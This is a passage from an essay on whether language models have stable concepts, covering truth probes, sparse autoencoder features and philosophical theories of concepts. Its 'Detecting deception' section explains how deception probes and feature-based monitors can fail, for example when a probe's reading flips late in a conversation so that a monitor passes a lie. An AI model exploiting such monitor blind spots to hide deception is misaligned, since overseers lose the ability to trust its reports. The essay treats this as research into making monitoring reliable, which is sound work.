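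A concept can move a long way inside a model and still be stable. Suppose that in a neutral context the hidden states for hammer, saw and gecko are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (6, 0), and that a new context moves them to (3, 2), (4.5, 2) and (8, 4). Every item has moved by at least 3.6, more than three times the original distance between the two tools. But the distances between the items have changed only from 1, 5 and 6 to 1.5, 4.0 and 5.4, and the two sets correlate at 0.99. Comparing the saw's hidden state with its earlier one would therefore suggest that the concept had changed greatly, even though its relations to the other items had hardly changed. The remaining changes, such as the saw moving closer to the gecko, could occur because the new context gives more weight to some features, as in Tversky's account of human similarity.

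The paper's main results only partly support its suggestion that concepts are stable in this relational sense, because they compare different models in the same context. Two models could both completely rearrange their concepts when the context changed and still agree with each other, if they rearranged them in the same way. To show that relations survive a change of context, a researcher would have to correlate the similarity tables that one model produces for different prompts, such as the one about categories and the one about feelings. The reverse dictionary study compared contexts within one model, but only very similar ones.

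Context can also change how a model represents the relations between concepts. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that when a prompt stated a rule relating a set of concepts, the rule determined whether the model's representations formed a cycle or a branching tree, even when this conflicted with what the model had learned in training. The new structure appeared even when the prompt included no question about it, though it was clean only in larger models. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that the geometry of representations in Gemma 2 also depended on the type of task, and suggests that models have a set of mechanisms and that the context determines which one they use.

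Neither result shows that a model's concepts are unstable. A reader can reason about a novel whose calendar has a branching week without losing the ordinary concept of a week. A model that kept its usual structure regardless of the prompt would be worse at following the novel. Relational stability therefore has to mean that relations stay the same unless the context gives a reason to change them. This definition is reasonable, but it requires an independent account of what counts as a reason.

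### Moving the line between true and not true

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off hidden states. A linear probe for truth multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results, and classifies a statement as true if

$$w\cdot h+b>0$$

The weights $w$ and the threshold $b$ are learned from labelled statements. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) presents evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements in a way that such a probe can detect. But someone has to label the statements, and the right label isn't obvious for one such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true only in a cartoon.

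Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned this uncertainty into an experiment on 21 open models. Their statements concerned the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Besides true and false statements, they used fictional ones like the example above and synthetic ones about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." At first, they labelled only the genuinely true statements as true. Then they relabelled a group of fictional or synthetic statements as true, retrained the probe, and measured the retraction rate:

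$$\rho=\frac{\text{true statements the first probe accepts and the second rejects}}{\text{true statements the first probe accepts}}$$

The median retraction rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. The test set contained roughly 690 true statements about cities, so the typical model's probe stopped classifying no more than about 13 of them as true when the definition of truth changed. Synthetic statements often caused more retractions than fictional ones, though less consistently for probes than for prompts. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, the first version of the study, reported the largest shifts for unfamiliar statements in sixteen models.

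The results were very different when the researchers tried to make the same change with a prompt. They placed 100 fictional or synthetic statements before a question asking whether a true statement was true, false or neither. After synthetic statements, the typical model stopped calling 51% or 53% of the true statements about cities true, depending on how the researchers had made up the names. For word definitions, the figures were 49% and 67%. Fictional statements had less effect, at 17% to 27% for cities and 29% to 34% for definitions.

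The two tests changed different things, so together they don't show that the models' internal beliefs are stable and only their answers are fragile. Retraining the probe leaves the hidden states unchanged, and the low rates show that true statements are mostly far enough from the others that several different boundaries will separate them. The prompt changes the hidden states, and after 100 lines of nonsense the models may have answered as if the question were about an invented world too. A researcher could compare the two fairly by applying the original probe to the hidden states that the models compute after those 100 lines. If the probe still classified the true statements as true, the models would have kept the distinction internally while giving a different answer.

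Researchers can also get different results from the same answers by scoring them differently. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models about moral stories in six languages and scored each reply twice, once by its opening "yes" or "no" and once by the meaning of the whole sentence. The two sets of scores had a median correlation of 0.99 for plain questions, but 0.67 for negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Both sets came from the same replies, so the models' judgements hadn't changed. The first scoring method assumed that "yes" always meant the action was wrong, but some replies that began with "yes" meant the opposite.

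### Splitting hidden states into features

A probe finds only the property its trainer has thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for properties without labels, by learning to rebuild hidden states from a large collection of reusable parts:

$$h\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and each $f_i$ is how strongly that part is active for the current token. Researchers call the parts features and the collection a dictionary. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt hidden state while keeping nearly all the $f_i$ at zero, either by penalising activity or by allowing only the $k$ strongest features (the "TopK" design). Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature to find out what it represents. Many features have recognisable meanings, which raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would list the concepts a model uses.

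Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so that dictionary had been missing some information altogether.

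A larger dictionary can merge basic features into combinations, rather than only add missing ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Training favours the larger dictionary because it needs fewer active features, even though "blue" and "square" are the more basic parts.

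To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions from a dictionary of 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. On average, about four parts were active for each feature, and together the parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The breakdown is far from exact, but it is hard to argue that the Einstein feature is indivisible. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

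Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary to a feature in the other. They counted the feature as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the direction used to detect the feature and the direction used to reconstruct the model's activations from it. The dictionaries shared 42% of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Training more dictionaries increased the number of matches slowly. With nine for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others.

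The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its match in the other dictionary responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. A researcher with only that other dictionary might never have learned that the model distinguishes such citations.

### Different axes for the same space

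Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) have since argued in *Position* that the disagreement is less serious than it appears from these figures. They showed that any two runs must find the same features, apart from order and scale, if exactly $k$ features are active each time, reconstruction is perfect, the data are varied enough, and the dictionary meets certain conditions. In a simulation with known features, TopK autoencoders learned features with a similarity of 0.97 to the true ones. On a real language model, the similarity between two runs was about 0.80.

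The 0.80 is an average cosine between matched features, not the share of features that match. The average would also be 0.80 if 60% of features matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.5, so a large minority of features could have no close counterpart. The advice to use TopK is also doubtful, because Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries depended more on their initial weights than an older design did.

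Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature in one run reappeared in the others. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Longer training reduced their share only to about 8%.

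The unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same subspace, a region that a limited number of directions can describe. Two maps can cover the same town, one with axes running north and east and the other with axes running north-east and north-west. The maps share no axis, but any location on one can be converted to the other. Similarly, two dictionaries may describe the same part of a model's hidden states with different features. Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that this can happen even when the data contain definite underlying features. The simulation doesn't prove that all instability in real models has this cause.

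As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. A feature that looks meaningful may therefore not be something the model has learned, which is why stability is worth measuring.

Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a model's hidden states almost equally well even when most of their features match only loosely or not at all. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the hidden states nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features had a strict match there. With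 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

None of this is evidence that the model's own concepts are unstable. The language model was exactly the same in every run, so the differences between dictionaries must come from the autoencoders. If researchers treated each dictionary as a separate task and applied step 3 of the argument, they would wrongly conclude that one unchanging network had many conflicting sets of concepts, because they would be assuming that a structure has only one correct description. But anyone who claims that a particular feature *is* the model's concept of Einstein needs to show that it reappears in other runs and at other dictionary sizes.

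### Detecting deception

Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers verify that, in another researcher's words, "a model will never lie". A single dictionary of features can't support that guarantee, because it might lack a feature for deception, or it might have separate features for bluffing, flattery and concealment but none for what they have in common.

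A general feature can also fail to activate in cases it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe how a dictionary can contain both a feature for words starting with L and a feature for "lion", with the general one inactive when the word is "lion". If the same thing happened with deception, the general feature might not activate on the kinds of lie that were common enough in the training data to have their own features, so a reading of zero would not be evidence of honesty.

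Training a probe on examples of deceptive and honest replies removes the need for a dictionary, but the result depends on how the examples are labelled. The trainer has to decide whether deception includes role play, tactful omissions and true statements chosen to mislead. The low retraction rates for truth probes are encouraging because they suggest that a probe can classify clear cases the same way even when the doubtful ones are relabelled. This may not hold for deception probes, though, since a model can be sincerely wrong about a fact, and it can deceive without stating anything false.

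Even when everyone agrees on the labels, a probe's reading can change with the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and the reverse. The changes affected information relevant to the conversation, while generic information mostly stayed the same. Suppose a monitor flags a reply when the model asserts something that a probe classifies as false. If the classification has flipped by the fiftieth message, the monitor could flag an honest answer and pass a lie. Testing the probe on generic facts might not reveal the problem, since those readings tend to be stable. Editing the model along a fixed direction isn't a safe substitute for monitoring, because the paper also found that these edits can have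 very different effects at different points in a conversation.

A detector's accuracy applies to the method, labels and contexts used to measure it. Before relying on it elsewhere, users would need to test it on long conversations with known lies about the topic under discussion, and retrain it with different random starting values and different labels for the doubtful cases. They should also compare it with another kind of detector. If each detector gives nearly the same results after every retraining, but their results differ for a particular set of replies, more training data of the same sort probably won't resolve the difference. Someone will have to read those replies and find out what each detector is responding to.

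## What theories of concept possession require by way of stability

A model's ratings may disagree with its triplet judgments, or two sparse autoencoders may describe its hidden states differently. Whether either result means that the model lacks a concept depends on what a concept is. Step 1 of the argument takes a stable concept to be a single structure that guides behaviour across tasks. Some theories of concepts require such a structure, others require something else to stay the same, and a few require hardly any stability.

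Suppose a language model sorts animals into reptiles and non-reptiles without mistakes, defines "reptile" well, and reasons correctly about reptiles. For example, it infers that tuataras have backbones when told that they are reptiles. But when researchers ask it several times to rate how similar a gecko is to an iguana on a scale from 1 to 7, it answers 6, then 2, then 5, and neither the wording nor the occasion explains the changes. GPT-3 was a little like this, though its ratings may have been consistently bad rather than erratic. Theories of concept possession differ on whether the imagined model has the concept of a reptile.

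### Similarity and prototype views

On similarity views, having a concept means having things arranged in the right way, with reptiles close to one another and further from everything else. Rosch's prototypes are one version. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors gave the idea a geometrical form. Things are points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size and colour, and a concept is a region of that space in which anything lying between two members is also a member. Prototypes produce such regions if each thing belongs with the nearest one. If $p_i$ is the prototype of category $i$, an animal $x$ belongs to $i$ when

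$$d_w(x,p_i)<d_w(x,p_j)\ \text{for every other } j,\qquad d_w(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(x_k-y_k)^2}$$

The weights $w_k$ represent how much each quality matters, and they can change with context. Gärdenfors's account therefore allows for the orderly variation that Tversky found in people, but not for variation without a reason. If the concept is the arrangement, a system with no settled arrangement doesn't have the concept, so disorderly answers count directly against possession. Step 1 fits this kind of theory best.

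Yet the erratic rater sorts reptiles perfectly, so if it uses this method, its distances can't be completely disordered, though they could still be fairly noisy. Suppose the gecko is 2 units from the reptile prototype and 10 from the tool prototype, and each distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The model will call the gecko a tool only if the errors close a gap of 8 units, which practically never happens. But if the gecko is 2 units from the iguana and 3 from the crocodile, the same errors will reverse the order of those two distances 24% of the time.

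Noisy distances should also cause sorting mistakes where two prototypes are close together, such as mistaking a slow worm, which is a legless lizard, for a snake. If the rater always gets such cases right, either its ratings don't reflect the distances it sorts by, or it doesn't sort by distance. If only the ratings are at fault, a similarity theorist could allow that the rater has the concept.

The second possibility raises a problem for similarity views in general, because people don't always sort by similarity either. People who know that a slow worm is a lizard group it with geckos even though it looks like a snake, and children who insist that a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look like a cat are going by its origin. If people can have a concept and still apply it without regard to similarity, a model's bad similarity judgements are weak evidence that it lacks the concept.

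Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that an internal structure represents part of the world only if the system's success at a task depends on how closely the two match. If researchers found a neat map of the reptiles in the rater's hidden states, they would still have to test whether the system uses it, by distorting the map and seeing whether the sorting gets worse.

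### Conceptual-role views

On conceptual-role views, a concept is the concept of a reptile because of how a thinker uses it, above all in inference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply this idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They were replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings because it has no contact with the things words refer to.

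Piantadosi and Hill use the postage stamp as one example. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be too small to see or exist only online, and nobody has considered all the possibilities, so acquaintance with actual stamps can't determine the concept. Roughly, the imagined stamps are all things someone pays for so that a letter will be delivered. A model that has learned how "stamp" relates to "pay", "letter" and "deliver" has therefore acquired important parts of the concept. They count reference as one part of a concept's role, but an optional one.

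If its role makes a concept what it is, any change of role threatens to change the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) discusses this problem for the meanings of words. Applied to concepts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the inferences a thinker draws with a concept help to make it the concept it is.
2. If some of them do, all of them do.
3. So a thinker keeps the same concept only while drawing exactly the same inferences with it.
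4. Any change of belief about a kind changes some of those inferences.
5. So any change of belief about a kind changes the concept of it.

The change also spreads through inferential links. "Squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", so a new belief about squirrels would eventually alter every concept a person has. This is very hard to accept, because it means that someone who learned that the Seattle zoo has four elephants would then have a different concept of an elephant. Nobody could change their mind about whether dogs make good pets, because the claim they now rejected would not be the one they used to believe.

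Most critics attack premise 2. Its defenders argue that nobody has found a principled line between inferences that define a concept and inferences that merely happen to be true, and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 against drawing one. Molecularists hold that a privileged part of the role is enough. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example of "chase". A molecularist might define it as "try to catch", so that people with very different theories of chasing could still share the concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example from developmental psychology. Children seem to grasp division once they understand, among a few other things, that repeatedly dividing a quantity never reduces it to zero.

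On the molecularist's view, the erratic rater has the concept of a reptile. It defines reptiles correctly and draws the basic inferences about them, and it would be strange if having the concept required stable similarity ratings but not these. But molecularists still have to explain how to choose which inferences a concept requires. Without that explanation, they can defend any claim that a system has a concept by calling its unstable inferences unimportant.

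Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues instead that holism need not lead to instability. All of a thinker's inferences could help determine a concept without every change in those inferences changing the concept. Similarly, an election result depends on every vote, but changing a few votes seldom changes the winner. The step from premise 2 to line 3 therefore needs the further assumption that each different set of inferences yields a different concept.

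Even a strict holist should hesitate to call the rater's concept unstable. The model's weights stay the same, so it begins every conversation with the same dispositions, including the disposition to rate geckos and iguanas erratically. Its total role is constant. What the holist should conclude is that the rater has a perfectly stable concept which differs from the human one. (By the same standard, no two people share a concept of a reptile either.)

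Piantadosi and Hill can't ignore the ratings altogether. They cite the match between models' similarity relations and people's as evidence that models have human-like roles, so a poor match must count as evidence against them. But they also think concepts can be richer or poorer. People had a concept of water before anyone knew its chemical composition, and chemistry enriched it without a sudden change from meaningless to meaningful. On this account, the rater probably has a poorer concept of a reptile than people do.

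A more basic doubt, which steadier ratings wouldn't remove, is whether the relations inside a language model are inferential roles at all. Millière and Buckner point out that Block's version of the theory required concepts to mediate between sensory input and behaviour, and a model trained on text has neither in any straightforward sense. They also question whether statistical correlations amount to inferences or only simulate them.

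### Representation-type views

Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea identify a concept with the representation, not the conception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor argued against every version of conceptual-role semantics. Fodor and Millikan hold that a concept's reference depends on its relation to things in the world.

Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, describes in more detail how such a representation might work. A concept is a temporary label in working memory. It combines with other labels to form thoughts and gives access to stored images, facts, feelings and skills. Someone who wonders whether a chair will fit in the car uses the concept of the car to call up an image of the space inside. They imagine the chair in various positions, then express the result as a thought, such as "It fits." On another day,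 they might use the same concept to recall what the car cost.

We would expect similarity judgements to shift under this arrangement. Shea notes that two people can seem alike when we think about dominance and quite different when we think about competence. A model might compare the gecko and the iguana by body plan on one occasion and by size on another. Its ratings would then change because it was using a different part of its conception, and the concept itself could stay the same. On this view, Step 1 is therefore false if "single structure" means a similarity structure.

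Some patients with brain damage resemble the erratic rater. In semantic aphasia, which Shea contrasts with semantic dementia, people keep much of their knowledge but have trouble selecting the part they need. They can do well on simple tasks and badly on complex ones, and they make errors of association, such as linking "squirrel" with "nuts". Distractions impair their performance, and cues improve it. These patients presumably still have a concept of a squirrel. If the rater's answers became steady when researchers asked only about body plan, it would probably also have a problem selecting what it knows. If its answers stayed erratic even on simple questions, missing information would be a better explanation.

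Representation-type views make instability almost too easy to excuse. A defender can attribute any inconsistency to the conception, so these views need an independent way to tell whether the concept was the same on both occasions. Shea counts two labels as the same concept if they connect to the same stores of information, even if the labels differ in physical form. A store remains the same one as long as it persists, even while its contents change.

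Machery (2026), reviewing *Concepts at the Interface* under the same title, doubts that this works. A label calls up different information on different occasions, so its connection to a piece of information can only mean that it *could* call that information up. But thinking about cats could also call up knowledge of poetry. If that knowledge belongs to the store for cats, so does nearly everything else, and the store no longer identifies one concept. Machery adds that logical reasoning is supposed to depend on form. To get from "all reptiles have scales" and "geckos are reptiles" to "geckos have scales", a thinker must treat the two occurrences of "reptile" as the same, and a formal process can only use their form to do so. Shea's suggested reply is that labels keep the same form within an episode of reasoning but not necessarily across episodes. Machery asks why they shouldn't do so across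 episodes too.

The problem is more tractable for a language model. Its weights are a store that stays the same between conversations, and researchers can test the connections by editing hidden states, as Anthropic did when it swapped France for China. For the rater, they could use sorting and definition questions to find an edit that turns "gecko" into "tortoise" inside the network, then apply it while the model rates the gecko against the iguana many times. If the average rating fell, the ratings would depend, however noisily, on a representation that the model also uses for sorting. If it didn't change, the ratings would probably depend on something else.

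### Ability views and recombination

Other philosophers regard a concept as an ability to think about something in various ways. Gareth Evans's generality constraint turns this into a test. Someone who can think that the gecko is green and that the tortoise is slow must also be able to think that the gecko is slow.

Evans's constraint doesn't mention similarity, so the rater's trouble with the scale isn't direct evidence that it fails the constraint. But recombination requires its own kind of stability, since a concept must contribute the same thing to each thought. If "gecko" stood for a lizard in one sentence and a brand of climbing shoe in the next, the two sentences wouldn't share a concept. Inference tests this, because a conclusion follows from two premises only if their common term means the same in both. The rater meets this condition, at least for the inferences it gets right.

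Real networks have done well on part of this test. Millière and Buckner review experiments in which researchers left certain combinations out of artificial training data, for example by including a word only as the subject of a sentence and then testing it as the object. Standard transformers were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but they failed almost completely at building structures absent from the training data, such as more deeply nested phrases. Researchers later traced some of these failures to quirks in how the test data were written, and removing them improved the networks' performance considerably. Producing "the gecko is slow" only requires putting a known word in a new place, which the networks did best.

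Producing the words isn't enough, however, because a program that fills in templates could print "the gecko is slow" without thinking anything. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp makes the related point that an animal might be able to represent a fruit as blue only when it sees a blue fruit, and be unable to draw any useful conclusion from it. Such an animal would satisfy the constraint in a much weaker way than a person does. A serious test would therefore require the rater to work out what follows from an unfamiliar combination, such as whether a tortoise with a gecko's feet could climb out of a glass tank.

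Some reasoning depends on similarity, which complicates the imaginary case. Suppose the rater learns that geckos have a newly discovered enzyme and must judge whether iguanas or crocodiles are more likely to have it too. A good answer depends partly on how alike the animals are, and in the experiment with the made-up word "daxable", models extended new properties partly according to similarity. A model with no steady sense of similarity should therefore give erratic answers here as well. If its answers are steady, it must have a usable sense of similarity that the rating task fails to bring out.

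### Function and deference

Externalists hold that what a concept refers to depends partly on facts outside the thinker's head, including how other people use the word. Tyler Burge describes someone who thinks sofas are religious artefacts. This person still has the concept of a sofa, just as the patient with the mistaken belief about arthritis still has the concept of arthritis. Erratic opinions about which reptiles are alike are a much milder fault, so on most externalist views they do not rule out having the concept. The harder question is whether a language model can share a community's concepts at all.

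The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that a chatbot could represent things other than words, but that a bare language model such as GPT-3 could not. According to Butlin, a state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, and a system's functions depend on what its makers designed or trained it to do. A network trained only to continue text needs information about words, so it represents words. People can also use it to answer trivia questions, but that doesn't give it a new function, because this later use didn't shape the system. A medical chatbot built to diagnose patients does have functions that concern rashes and headaches, even though it handles only text.

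By deferring to other speakers, a chatbot can share human concepts even of things it has never experienced, such as headaches. Suppose it calls a drawing in marker pen a "tattoo" and changes how it uses the word when the user corrects it. It is then relying on other speakers to settle what counts as a tattoo, much as most people rely on doctors to settle what counts as arthritis.

Butlin's distinction between models and chatbots has since become less clear. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo that training on human preferences selects internal states partly for making answers factually accurate. That would give a model functions that concern the world. Developers now routinely train chat models this way, so if the argument is right, current assistants count as chatbots in Butlin's sense.

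Deference also requires a system to respond to correction in a stable way. Suppose a reptile specialist tells the rater that geckos and iguanas are fairly similar, and it settles on 5. Another user then insists that they have nothing in common, and it moves to 1. This model is following whoever spoke last rather than deferring to experts. A correction also normally leaves the weights unchanged, so the next conversation starts with the old usage, whereas Burge's sofa believer would presumably remember being corrected. It's unclear whether accepting corrections is enough if the system loses them when each conversation ends.

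Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the whole approach in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meanings only if they are produced with certain intentions, that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, and that neither deference nor conceptual roles can take their place. At the other extreme is Jessica Pepp's proposal, described by Millière and Buckner, that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a word's reference. If Pepp is right, models can easily refer to reptiles, but knowing that they do wouldn't help a researcher much in predicting how they will sort, rate or reason.

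### Doing without the notion

The last proposal, from Machery's *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, is to stop asking about concepts. Machery first defines a concept as the body of knowledge about something that people retrieve by default in most of their thinking about it. This definition requires some stability, which Machery argues human memory provides. In an experiment by Barsalou, people took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after a sentence about a skunk under a willow as after one in which the smell mattered. But they were slower to confirm that a roof can be walked on when the sentence had nothing to do with standing on it. Some knowledge therefore seems to come to mind whatever the context, which is hard to reconcile with the thesis that all concepts are ad hoc.

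Machery thinks people usually have several default bodies of knowledge about the same kind of thing, such as a prototype, a set of remembered examples and a theory. In his view, these have so little in common that psychologists can make useful generalisations about prototypes or about theories but not about concepts as such, so they should stop using the word "concept".

Machery gives two signs that two pieces of knowledge belong to different bodies of knowledge. One is that retrieving the first does not help a person retrieve the second. The other is that they lead to conflicting judgements and the person regards neither as open to correction by the other. For example, the belief that grandmothers have grey hair and the belief that they are mothers of parents lead to conflicting judgements about a young-looking grandmother. People correct the first belief by the second, so the two can belong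 to the same body.

On this view, the erratic rater seems to have a theory of reptiles but may lack a usable prototype, and there is no further question about whether it has *the* concept. However, having several bodies of knowledge would explain disagreement between tasks better than it would explain erratic answers within one task. Each body should give a fairly steady answer, so the ratings should cluster, perhaps around 6 when the model draws on a theory and around 2 when it draws on remembered examples. Ratings scattered across the whole scale would suggest that the model isn't drawing on any body of knowledge. Researchers could also show the model its conflicting ratings and see whether it consistently withdraws the same one.

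Critics argue that "prototype" and "theory" can't fully replace the word "concept". Vision may also use prototypes, and *theoretical indispensability of concepts* (2020) argues that psychologists need the word to distinguish these from the prototypes that combine freely in thought. *How to cut a concept?*, a review of Machery's book, points out that if several bodies of knowledge serve the same ability, something has to determine which one a person uses and which one prevails when they conflict. A theory of how people do this might supply the general findings about concepts that Machery thinks are missing. But even if Machery is right, the argument about language models could be restated to conclude that they lack stable prototypes, or that they lack stable theories. Each version would need its own evidence.

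### More and less demanding definitions

The six approaches give these answers about the erratic rater, with conceptual-role views split in two:

| View | Does it have the concept of a reptile? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | No, unless its ratings misreport a steadier arrangement | Steady similarities in another task, such as triplets |
| Conceptual role, every inference counts | It has a stable concept, but not the human one | Drawing all the inferences people draw |
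| Conceptual role, a privileged part counts | Yes | Errors in its definition or basic inferences |
| Representation type | Probably | Signs that sorting, defining and reasoning use unconnected representations |
| Ability | Yes, if it can reason with new combinations | Failure on unfamiliar combinations |
| Externalist | Yes, if it has suitable functions and defers to experts | Training only to continue text, or accepting any correction |
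| Machery | The question should be about its prototype, examples and theory | Evidence that these bodies of knowledge have enough in common |

The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "concept". In *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's book, Fisher argues that language models fail Shea's test for having concepts. A person deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can imagine its scent and the sound of the bees. Language models can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so. Fisher leaves open whether they share the human capacity for abstract reasoning.

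Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, replies that "concept" is a theoretical term that researchers can define more or less demandingly. A demanding definition could require everything Shea finds in human thought, including working memory, deliberate control of attention and a shared mental space for combining information from different systems. A narrow one could require only the capacity for general-purpose combination, and would cover young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. Having concepts in the narrow sense would not be enough for the powerful kinds of reasoning people can do. Shea recommends that researchers state which features they mean and what those features explain.

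Shea still sees a deep difference between people and current chatbots, which don't mix reasoning with simulation as people do. But this difference may be partly a matter of degree. Shea suggests that if a model has learned from text how colours resemble one another, that knowledge might count as a special-purpose system in which the model could run simulations. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) goes further and treats concept possession itself as graded, with a measure based on information theory. On a graded account, the rater would have more of the concept than a system that also sorted badly.

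Different definitions are useful for different purposes, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary. The ratings matter to someone who wants to arrange a museum's reptile collection by similarity, but not to someone who wants to know whether the rater will recognise a newly discovered lizard as a reptile. In people, the abilities these tasks need mostly occur together, so psychologists seldom had to decide which of them the word "concept" required. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns may reveal parts of the meaning of "concept" that earlier work mostly overlooked.

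A critic has to use the same definition of "stable concept" throughout the argument. If it means a steady similarity structure, erratic ratings are relevant evidence for step 4, but step 5 becomes the much less obvious claim that nobody can understand anything about reptiles without such a structure. If it means whatever a thinker needs to define, sort and reason about reptiles, step 5 is far more plausible, but the erratic rater already has a stable concept in that sense.

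## Whether unstable concepts rule out understanding

Step 5 of the argument, that understanding requires stable concepts, can be read strictly or loosely. It might require that a system's feature lists, triplets and ratings all yield one similarity structure, or only that the system use its words in some regular way. The looser requirement is much easier to defend, but a model can meet it and still produce ratings as bad as GPT-3's. The argument against language models doesn't depend on the converse claim, that a system with stable concepts must understand, but anyone who takes rising consistency scores as a sign of growing understanding relies on something like that claim.

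### Why some stability is necessary

Suppose a model used the word "gecko" for a lizard in one sentence, a kitchen appliance in the next and a mood in the third, with nothing in the context to explain the changes. What the model means by "gecko" must depend on something, such as how it uses the word, what happens inside the network, or how either is connected to the world. If none of these makes "gecko" mean a lizard rather than an appliance, there is no fact about what the model means by the word, and so nothing for it to understand or misunderstand.

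Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, traces a related argument to Enlightenment philosophy. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water. Someone who judged it straight in the air and bent in the water, and did not care at all that these judgments conflict, would not be treating them as two appearances of one object. Some concern for consistency is therefore part of thinking about an object at all. The same goes for beliefs, since it is hard to say what an agent believes if it asserts both a claim and its negation and sees no need to choose between them.

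People contradict themselves too, so Queloz requires only that a system strive for consistency. This means that it tends to produce statements that fit together, and to detect and correct conflicts, either unprompted or after someone points them out. Neither tendency requires desires or consciousness. A model can meet this standard even if its triplets and ratings disagree, as long as it tends to resolve contradictions once they are noticed. GPT-4o did something similar when it seemed to recognise that its own lines didn't rhyme.

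Models do worse at staying consistent between conversations than within one. Queloz compares them to newspapers, which the satirist Karl Kraus described as indifferent to whether today's edition contradicts yesterday's. The comparison is a little unfair, because editors can read yesterday's paper, while a model usually has no access to its other conversations. Someone with severe amnesia would also contradict yesterday's statements without noticing. A fairer test would show the model both answers and ask whether they conflict. It would also need compatible pairs, because a model that apologises whenever anyone questions it would otherwise seem to be correcting its mistakes.

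A defender of Queloz could reply that amnesia explains the contradictions without removing them, so the user still faces statements that nobody could believe all at once. That is a good reason to want more consistent models, but it doesn't show that a model fails to understand what it says in each conversation. The argument from total inconsistency supports only a weak version of step 5, and no experiment in the earlier sections found a model close to total inconsistency.

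### Sound mechanisms and shortcuts

A system can also give inconsistent answers because several mechanisms produce them and only some of these mechanisms are any good. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.
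- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can include keeping track of facts as they change.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

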